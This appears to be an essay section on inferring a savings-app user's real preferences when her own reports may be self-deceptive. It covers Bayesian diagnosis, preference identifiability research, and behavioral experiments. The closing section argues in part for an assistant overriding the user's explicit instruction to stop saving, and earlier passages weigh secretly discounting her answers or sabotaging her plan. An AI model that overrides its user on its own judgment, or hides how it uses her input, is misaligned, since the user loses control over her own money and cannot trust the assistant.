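Suppose Ana tells an assistant each month how much of her savings she will leave untouched, and for five months she leaves less than she said. The assistant can't be certain why her reports are wrong, but it can compare explanations. Before looking at the results, it gives self-deception a probability of 20 percent, honest changes of mind during the month 30 percent, and random slips 50 percent.

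The assistant then needs the chance of five flattering errors under each explanation. If random slips are as likely to flatter her as not, the chance that all five do is (1/2)^5, or 1/32. Suppose the chance is 0.8 if she is deceiving herself and 0.2 if she keeps changing her mind. Using Bayes' rule, the assistant multiplies each explanation's initial probability by the corresponding chance, then divides each result by the sum of the products, 0.236.

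| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of five flattering errors | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-deception | 20% | 0.8 | 0.160 | 68% |
| Change of mind | 30% | 0.2 | 0.060 | 25% |
| Random slips | 50% | 1/32 | 0.016 | 7% |

Self-deception is now the most likely explanation, but there is still about a one in three chance that it is wrong. The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. If Ana made one slip at the start, such as working from her gross pay, and repeated it every month, the five errors count as only one. The chance of seeing these errors if they were slips is then 1/2 instead of 1/32. After the update, slips have a probability of 53 percent and self-deception has 34 percent.

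Or suppose Ana's changes of mind nearly always go toward spending, so that the chance of a flattering error under that explanation is also 0.8. The probability of self-deception then falls to 38 percent, and that of a change of mind rises to 58 percent. Their ratio is still the original 2 to 3, and another fifty flattering errors wouldn't alter it if both explanations made them equally likely. The calculation also gives no probability to explanations the assistant hasn't thought of, such as a habit of forgetting about bills.

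### Separating goals from biases

As *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, no data can change the relative probability of two theories that always make the same predictions. The choice between them doesn't affect prediction, but it matters to an assistant that has to decide whether to protect Ana's savings from her withdrawals or accept the withdrawals as what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this is a general problem. They divide a person into a *reward function*, R, which represents her goals, and a *planner*, p, which turns those goals into behavior and includes all her biases. Her behavior is then p(R). Even an observer who can predict everything she does still has to work out both p and R, and many pairs fit. For example, all of these predict the same transfers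 from Ana:

| What Ana wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| To save more than she does | She gives in to temptation |
| To do exactly what she does | She always chooses the best act |
| Nothing in particular | She would act this way whatever her goals were |
| The opposite of what she does | She always chooses the worst act |

The last two seem absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule them out by preferring simpler explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Given a description of Ana's behavior, any of the last three explanations takes only a little more code. A realistic account of her biases needs much more detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

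Reversing both the goals and the planner also produces an explanation of about the same length. Ana could be someone who wants to save and often fails, or equally someone who wants to squander her money and often fails at that.

The argument depends on the choice of programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations are short. Another weakness is that their claim that realistic explanations are more complex is a conjecture, which they support with qualitative arguments.

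Asking Ana what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answers are also behavior, and her planner may include a tendency to flatter herself. The assistant needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, assumptions about goals or rationality that it can't derive from observation. It might assume, for example, that people are usually right about what they want when they are calm and have nothing to gain. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. But these judgments vary between cultures, and the order of questions can affect how people assess their own values.

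Later research has mostly explored which assumptions are enough to infer preferences from choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods from economics and machine learning. One common solution is to fix the value of one option. In a study of people reading serialized fiction, researchers assumed that giving up on a story was worth zero, which let them estimate the value of reading on. Google Maps researchers estimated people's route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Such methods can be very useful when it is reasonable to assume that people choose fairly well, but that assumption is in doubt for Ana's savings.

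*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) instead tries to learn people's biases from data. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, an early version of this work still starts by assuming that people are close to rational, apart from some noise.

A person's bias can help reveal what she wants if the observer already knows what the bias is. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward she prefers, so an observer learns nothing about her preference. An over-optimistic person risks going for the reward she likes better. The assistant could learn more from Ana's plans if it knew how overconfident she was, but it would have to find that out first.

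*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) concludes that the values behind a choice "can be recovered from the choice itself," but it relies on a model of how people choose. That model supplies the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary, so the paper only seems to contradict them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues consider people who are still learning to get what they want. They prove that some methods can infer such people's preferences under certain conditions, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. Their learners improve with experience, but someone who keeps explaining away bad results may not.

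*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of person as a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, some of which she misperceives. An observer sees her choices but not the results. Suppose a savings plan goes well in half of all months, but Ana mistakes 40 percent of the bad months for good ones. She then thinks it goes well in 70 percent of months. If she misperceives other plans in the same way, she will choose exactly like an unbiased person whose plans really go that well. The observer can only guess which of the two she is, however long it watches. Unlike this observer, Ana's assistant can see her balance, though not how satisfied she was with each month.

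If the bias grows with the user's confidence, the observer can learn more by intervening. In Biechy and colleagues' test, the observer makes the user's chosen option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user loses faith in the option and switches, while one with a strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it. If the user starts out confident enough, a limited number of failures will distinguish the two types with as little error as the observer wants. The test can fail if the bias doesn't depend on confidence. For instance, someone who overlooks some of her successes but always notices failures would react to a run of failures like anyone else.

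To use this test, Ana's assistant would have to sabotage her savings plan, which would harm her and give her good reason to stop trusting the assistant. Even then, if she stuck with the failing plan, the assistant would learn that she discounts bad news, but not whether she does so because she wants to think well of herself.

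## Correcting a distorted report

If the assistant suspects that Ana's "30 percent" is flattery but can't prove it, correcting for this by giving her answers less weight can make them less informative, according to the self-signaling model.

### Giving the report less weight

In the earlier example, half of all Anas are patient, an unsuitable plan loses Ana 6, being sure that she is patient is worth 10, and k is the chance that her report decides the plan. If q is the share of impatient Anas who say "30%", the good news and the expected loss balance when

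10/(1 + q) = 6k

As k falls, Ana loses less by giving a flattering answer, so q has to rise to keep the two sides equal. At k = 5/6, every impatient Ana says "30%", so q can't rise any further.

| Chance k that the report decides | Impatient Anas who say "30%" | Chance that "30%" comes from a patient Ana | All Anas who get the wrong plan because of their report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 60% | 33% |
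| 0.9 | 85% | 54% | 38% |
| 5/6 | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| 2/3 | 100% | 50% | 33% |

A small discount therefore does more harm than none. Each flattering answer is less likely to take effect, but the number of them grows faster than that likelihood falls. The assistant has to lower k to two thirds before the harm returns to its level with no discount.

The assistant must also choose a plan when it doesn't follow Ana's report. Suppose it then uses her bank record, which indicates the right plan for four Anas in five. If it always followed the report, it would choose the wrong plan for 33 percent of Anas, and if it always followed the record, for 20 percent. With k at 5/6, it would be wrong for 45 percent, so in this example partly relying on her report is worse than either always following it or not asking for it.

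The result assumes that Ana notices the discount, that her expected loss shrinks in proportion to it, and that she reads her own answers rationally. If she instead takes them at face value, every impatient Ana says "30%" at any k, so a discount can't make the answers worse and will help if the record is any good. The evidence is mixed. Bodner's charity pledges fit the prediction, but Grossman found no significant rise in generosity when choices were less likely to count. The calculation is a reason to test a discount before relying on it, but it doesn't show that discounting fails with real people.

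If the assistant kept the discount secret, Ana couldn't adapt to it. But the assistant would be misleading her about how it uses what she says, and she would probably find out over several years of paydays.

The same equation suggests two better remedies, both of which act before Ana makes her report. If the good news were worth 5 instead of 10, an impatient Ana would lose more by flattering herself than she gained, and with k at 1 she would answer honestly. The assistant could also ask about this payday instead of next year, so that she feels the whole loss when she answers.

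### Asking before the motive appears

Before Ana sees a coat she wants, she has less reason to make excuses about her later self. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, tested whether this kind of timing matters by having online participants advise clients on two products. Product A gave the client a 60 percent chance of $2. Product B's chance was either 80 or 40 percent, and the adviser saw one random draw from it as a clue to which. Advisers also earned 15 cents for recommending one particular product. Some learned which one before they saw the clue, and others afterwards.

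When the clue favored one product and the commission favored the other, 79 percent of advisers who saw the commission first recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62 percent of those who saw the clue first. Both groups knew about the commission by the time they gave their advice, so the benefit came from judging the clue before knowing about the commission. Advisers who saw both at once behaved much like those who saw the commission first.

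So the assistant should ask Ana about her later self in an ordinary week and save the answer, rather than ask whether that self will mind on the same screen that asks whether to release 300 euros for a coat. This is an extrapolation from advice given to strangers, and even with the better order, most advisers recommended the option that paid them. The method also works better against excuses than against self-flattery. The assistant can ask before Ana wants a coat, but it can't ask before she wants to think of herself as patient, because that wish probably began long before she had an assistant.

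Some people want this protection. In another experiment, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia let advisers choose whether to see the clue or the commission first. When seeing the clue first cost 5 cents, a third of the commission, 30 percent still chose it, while 41 percent chose to see the commission first when that cost the same amount. Many of those who preferred to see the clue first said they wanted to limit their own bias.

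The researchers didn't always give advisers the order they had chosen, which let them compare people with the same preference. Among advisers who wanted to see the commission first, those who did so were about 10 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid them. Among those who wanted to see the clue first, those who did were 9 points less likely to recommend it. The order therefore affected both people who had asked for protection and people who had tried to avoid it. This bears on the dynamic paradox of self-deception, because the advisers who wanted to see the commission first had deliberately chosen the order that made a self-serving judgment easier, and it still influenced them.

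### Showing people their own records

An assistant that keeps dated records can remind Ana of what she has forgotten. The best evidence for doing this comes from *Motivated Procrastination* (Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy, 2024). Participants had to transcribe strings of numbers into letters, a job most of them disliked. They didn't know how many strings they would have to finish by the last of three sessions, but at the end of the first, the researchers gave each of them an imperfect hint about the number. Two weeks later, the researchers reminded some participants of the hint and then asked everyone how likely a light workload was.

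Among people who had received a bad hint, those who got no reminder thought a light workload was 10 percentage points (24 percent) more likely than those who got one did. The reminder made no significant difference for people with a good hint, although ordinary forgetting should have weakened both kinds of hint.

The optimism also affected how much people did when the researchers unexpectedly offered them the chance to do some of the work that day. Each extra 10 points of optimism led people to complete an estimated 7 percent fewer strings, which left more for the final session. Similarly, if the assistant reminded Ana of last spring's pension forecast before asking about her savings, she might find it harder to assume she will be comfortable later.

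A reminder should include how reliable the old information was. Bénabou and Henkel describe an experiment by Hagenbach and colleagues in which people received a message about their intelligence test result and were told how reliable it was. Two days later, everyone saw the message again, but only some were reminded of its reliability. Without that reminder, people who had received bad news remembered it as less reliable than it had been and stayed too confident. A reminder of Ana's old wishes should likewise include the occasion on which she stated them, as in "You said 30 percent on January 2, the day after you made your resolutions."

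Records only help people who look at them, and many of the Kenyan parents in Müller's study turned down an offer to see their old answers even though looking would have earned them money. Bénabou and Henkel describe a similar pattern in an experiment by González-Jiménez, who gave people high or low status in a group regardless of their ability. Low-ability people with high status became as confident as high-ability people, and stayed that way partly by checking feedback on their performance less often.

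How the assistant offers a record may matter as much as what the record contains. In Grossman's version of the moral wiggle room game, which Bénabou and Henkel review, fewer people avoided the information when they had to choose actively whether to see it. Almost no one avoided it when they would see it unless they opted out. The assistant could therefore show Ana her withdrawals whenever it asks her for a new savings rate, with a button to hide them.

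Still, people don't always learn from seeing a record of their behavior. The gym members who saw a graph of their own visits made the same forecasts as before. This may depend on how much interpretation the record needs. A hint about a workload bears directly on how much work remains, but a member looking at twenty weeks of missed visits can find a reason why the next four will be different. Ana's withdrawals are more like the gym visits, because she has an explanation for each one.

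### Rewards and announced checks

The assistant could give Ana a reason to be accurate, for instance by waiving a month's fee if she correctly forecasts how much of her savings she will withdraw. Paying participants in Zimmermann's study helped them recall bad news they seemed to have forgotten after a month, but payment did little for the parents in Müller's study after ten years. An assistant that uses rewards should therefore use them early. It can also reward accuracy only about things it can check, such as Ana's withdrawals, and it can't check her wishes.

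Rewarding accurate forecasts has a further problem when the person controls the outcome. If Ana forecasts that she will withdraw 200 euros and has withdrawn only 100 by the end of the month, she can earn the reward by withdrawing another 100. If she forecasts no withdrawals, the reward becomes a payment for leaving her savings alone. She may welcome that, but her accuracy would then reflect the reward's effect on her behavior rather than her self-knowledge.

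It is easier for the assistant to announce a check, perhaps by saying, "I'll compare this with your account on the 30th." Drobner found that people stopped interpreting news about themselves too favorably when they expected to learn the truth soon afterwards. But the participants in Cordes and colleagues' experiment were too optimistic about their workload even though they knew they would learn the true amount two weeks later. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the delay may not explain the contrast. Still, two weeks seems to leave people enough time to enjoy a pleasant belief, and Ana won't learn how she feels at seventy for decades. An announced check might make her forecast for the month more realistic without changing her excuse about old age.

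### Questions that don't flatter, and small trials

The assistant can also word a question so that the answer reveals less about the person. In the self-signaling equation, it would be trying to make Ana's belief in her patience the same after "10%" as after "30%". The clerics' argument about postponing the Ramadan fast probably helped students read the exam graph in this way, because they could read it accurately and still see themselves as observant. Similarly, the assistant could tell Ana, if it is true, that many careful people with her income and rent save 10 percent.

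The sentence "many careful people save 10 percent" might also give her an excuse. Someone who wants to spend can take it as permission, just as someone who wants to feel patient can take it as reassurance. The assistant might have to judge which way her answers usually err before it chooses its words, often from weak evidence.

People also answer differently when they have to refuse explicitly. Bénabou and Henkel describe a field experiment by Adena and Huck in which an opera house asked people booking tickets online to donate to disadvantaged schoolchildren. Some customers could ignore the request. Others had to donate or tick "No, thank you" or "I have donated already" to continue, and they gave significantly more. If Ana must click "No, I don't want to save more" to close a message, she may agree to save more than she wants to. So requiring an explicit refusal seems useful for getting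 her to look at the facts, but harmful for finding out what she wants.

The assistant could suggest a trial instead of asking Ana what she wants. She could live on 80 percent of her pay for two months, keep the rest in an account she can reach, and then decide. Her decision would then draw on some experience of saving 20 percent instead of a guess about how it feels. She might still try harder than usual because she knows it is a trial, and two months of careful spending don't include a wedding or a car repair. She also can't learn anything about being seventy from a two-month trial.

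Trying something doesn't by itself correct an inflated belief. Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Looking at the Bright Side*, had people drag sliders to the middle of a scale by eye. The overconfident participants (166 of the 176 analyzed) got about 18 percent right but thought they had got half right. After a second round, those who had received no feedback still thought they had got half right. Those who had seen their true first-round score estimated 23 percent for the second round, much closer to the actual 15 percent. A trial for Ana would therefore need an agreed measure, such as the balance on the last day, which the assistant shows her at the end.

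Results that are easy to interpret seem to help people correct a distorted report. Cordes and colleagues cite an experiment by Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann in which people did a tedious task repeatedly, always knowing how much work there was, and became better at predicting their own behavior. Ana's spending varies more from month to month, so she can more easily blame circumstances.

### When optimism is useful

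A more accurate belief can make a person less willing to try. In Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch's second round, people could stop whenever they liked. Overconfident participants who had seen their true score worked through 13 screens of sliders on average, compared with 16 for those who hadn't seen it. Who saw the score was random, so the information caused the drop of about 19 percent.

It isn't clear that the informed participants were worse off. Each correct slider earned 5 cents, so at 18 percent accuracy a screen of 11 sliders paid about 10 cents for nearly a minute's work. The overconfident participants expected more than twice that. Those who learned the truth and left early may have made the better choice. The researchers' basic model implies that overconfident people work more than is good for them.

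Optimism is more likely to benefit someone who does less than she thinks best. The students whose belief in the value of studying peaked just before their exams had this problem. They regularly studied less than they had predicted, as Bönisch, König and colleagues (2025) found in *Beliefs as a Means of Self-Control?*. The students took the exam on one of two dates, and each group's estimates of the value of studying followed its own date, so news about the course that reached everyone can't explain the peak.

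This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Of the 214 students who answered the first survey, only 84 were in the main analysis, and the results were statistically significant only with the two groups combined. We also can't tell from the timing of a belief whether it made anyone study. Laboratory experiments come closer to showing an effect on effort. According to Bönisch and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of Huck et al. (2025), people who didn't know whether their rate of pay was high or low worked about as hard as people who knew it was high, and one-third chose not to find out. *The Role of Self-Confidence in Teamwork* (Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto, 2024) used easy and hard quizzes to raise or lower people's confidence, and found that overconfidence led to more effort and higher team revenue.

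However, the optimistic participants in Cordes and colleagues' experiment did less work, probably because they underrated how much effort they needed. That belief gives a person less reason to make an effort, whereas overrating what her effort will achieve gives her more. Ana's flattering "I'm patient enough to do this" overrates what her effort will achieve, and could help her leave her savings alone. Her excusing "I won't need much when I'm old" underrates how much effort she needs. So the argument for leaving useful optimism uncorrected applies to some flattering reports but hardly any excuses.

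Even a flattering belief can reduce effort. Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch point out that someone who stops once she reaches a fixed target will do less if she thinks she is good at the task. If Ana wants 10,000 euros by the time she is forty and is sure that she can save quickly, she may see no need to begin this year. People with false confidence can also draw the wrong lesson from failure. According to Bönisch and colleagues, Drobner and Orhun found that people who misjudge their own ability can also misjudge how much their effort achieves. Ana might blame a sound savings plan for a shortfall caused by her withdrawals.

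The assistant can keep enough money in Ana's current account for a bad month without commenting on her patience, so it needn't rely on her optimism or argue her out of it. If it wants to show her the record, the students' pattern suggests waiting until she has got through an expensive month, when she needs her confidence less. It should still answer truthfully if she asks.

### A report can be a resolution

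When Ana says "20 percent", she may be making a resolution rather than describing herself. A description of her wishes is wrong if it doesn't match them, but a resolution isn't false just because she has failed before. It can still be unwise or insincere. Her bank records are evidence against "I'm someone who saves 20 percent", but if she means "I'm going to start saving 20 percent", they suggest only that it will be difficult. An assistant that replaced her resolution with the 10 percent she has managed so far, without telling her, would be helping her keep the habit she is trying to change.

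The assistant can separate Ana's goal from her prediction by asking how much she is trying to save and how much she expects will still be there at the end of the year. If she says 20 and 10, she knows herself well and has set a goal, so the assistant has nothing to correct. If she says 20 and 20, the record is evidence about her prediction.

A resolution can also flatter Ana, because it feels good immediately and requires nothing of her until payday. Asking her to back it with a penalty would not settle whether she means it, since many of the savers in the Philippines chose penalties and then had to pay them. What she does in the first few weeks is probably better evidence than any agreement she signs.

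If she does mean it, she may want the assistant to remember her lapses. In Bénabou and Tirole's model of willpower, people resist temptation less when they expect to forget giving in. An assistant that excused every withdrawal as an exception would weaken the resolution it was trying to support.

### Overriding a sincere report

Suppose none of this works. Ana has seen her withdrawals, she still says her later self won't mind, and she tells the assistant to stop saving. The assistant could obey, or it could keep saving because it thinks she is deceiving herself.

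The first reason to obey her is that she has authority over her own life. Adults marry, change careers and have children based on flattering beliefs about themselves, and we don't usually think a better-informed bystander has the right to cancel their decisions. The assistant may also be wrong about her. In the worked example with five flattering errors in a row, a diagnosis of self-deception still had about a one in three chance of being wrong, even under favorable assumptions.

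Another argument is that the belief itself may be worth having. Cordes and colleagues point out that if people put off work because they enjoy expecting a light workload, delay may be the best choice for them. Forcing them to start early would take away that pleasure. On this view, an assistant that locks Ana's savings away for her own good could make her worse off, even if she later has more money.

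This argument is more convincing over four weeks than over forty years. The participants enjoyed two weeks of hope and then did the extra work themselves, while they could still remember the hope. If Ana enjoys believing at thirty that she won't need much, she bears the consequences at seventy. Anyone who considers the two selves' interests separately, as the assistant does, can't assume that the younger Ana's pleasure makes up for the older Ana's loss.

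That is the main argument for overriding her. Ana has special authority about what she wants now, but when she speaks for her later self she is making a prediction, and she gains if it is convenient. If she said her mother wouldn't mind having less in her account, the assistant would have good reason to check before moving the money, even if Ana was sincere. Ana can wrong her later self more easily than her mother, who can look at her bank statement and complain.

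The comparison with her mother has limits. Ana's later self will have made Ana's choices, including what to do with the money at thirty, and will live with their benefits as well as their costs. There are also many later selves. If each year of Ana's future counted as a separate person whom the present Ana might wrong, their combined interests would outweigh hers whenever she wanted to buy a coat or take a holiday, and she could never put enjoying her youth first.

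A reasonable compromise is to treat the two kinds of report differently. When Ana says what she wants now, the assistant should take her word for it once she has seen the facts, even if it suspects she is flattering herself. When she says what her later self will want, it should treat this as one piece of evidence alongside pension forecasts and the experience of older people. It can then give the later self some weight that Ana can't remove with an excuse alone. How much weight to give is a moral question, and researchers can't answer it by measuring self-deception better.

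Ana could settle part of it in advance by deciding, in a calm month, how the assistant should treat her when she wants to stop saving. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's results suggest that some users would ask for such limits and others would pay to avoid them. In their study, the order of information changed the advice even of people who had not wanted that order. A remedy can therefore work without consent, so the reason to ask Ana first has to be respect for her.

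The assistant also has a practical reason to be open with her. If it overrides her in secret, it lowers k, and once she notices, she can flatter or excuse herself with fewer consequences than before. Open disagreement carries a risk too, because people in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw disagreeable chatbots as highly biased, and Ana might switch to an assistant that agrees with her. But if the assistant tells her that it proposes to keep saving 10 percent, shows her why, and lets her change the figure, her answer still affects the amount saved, so she has a reason to think before she gives it.
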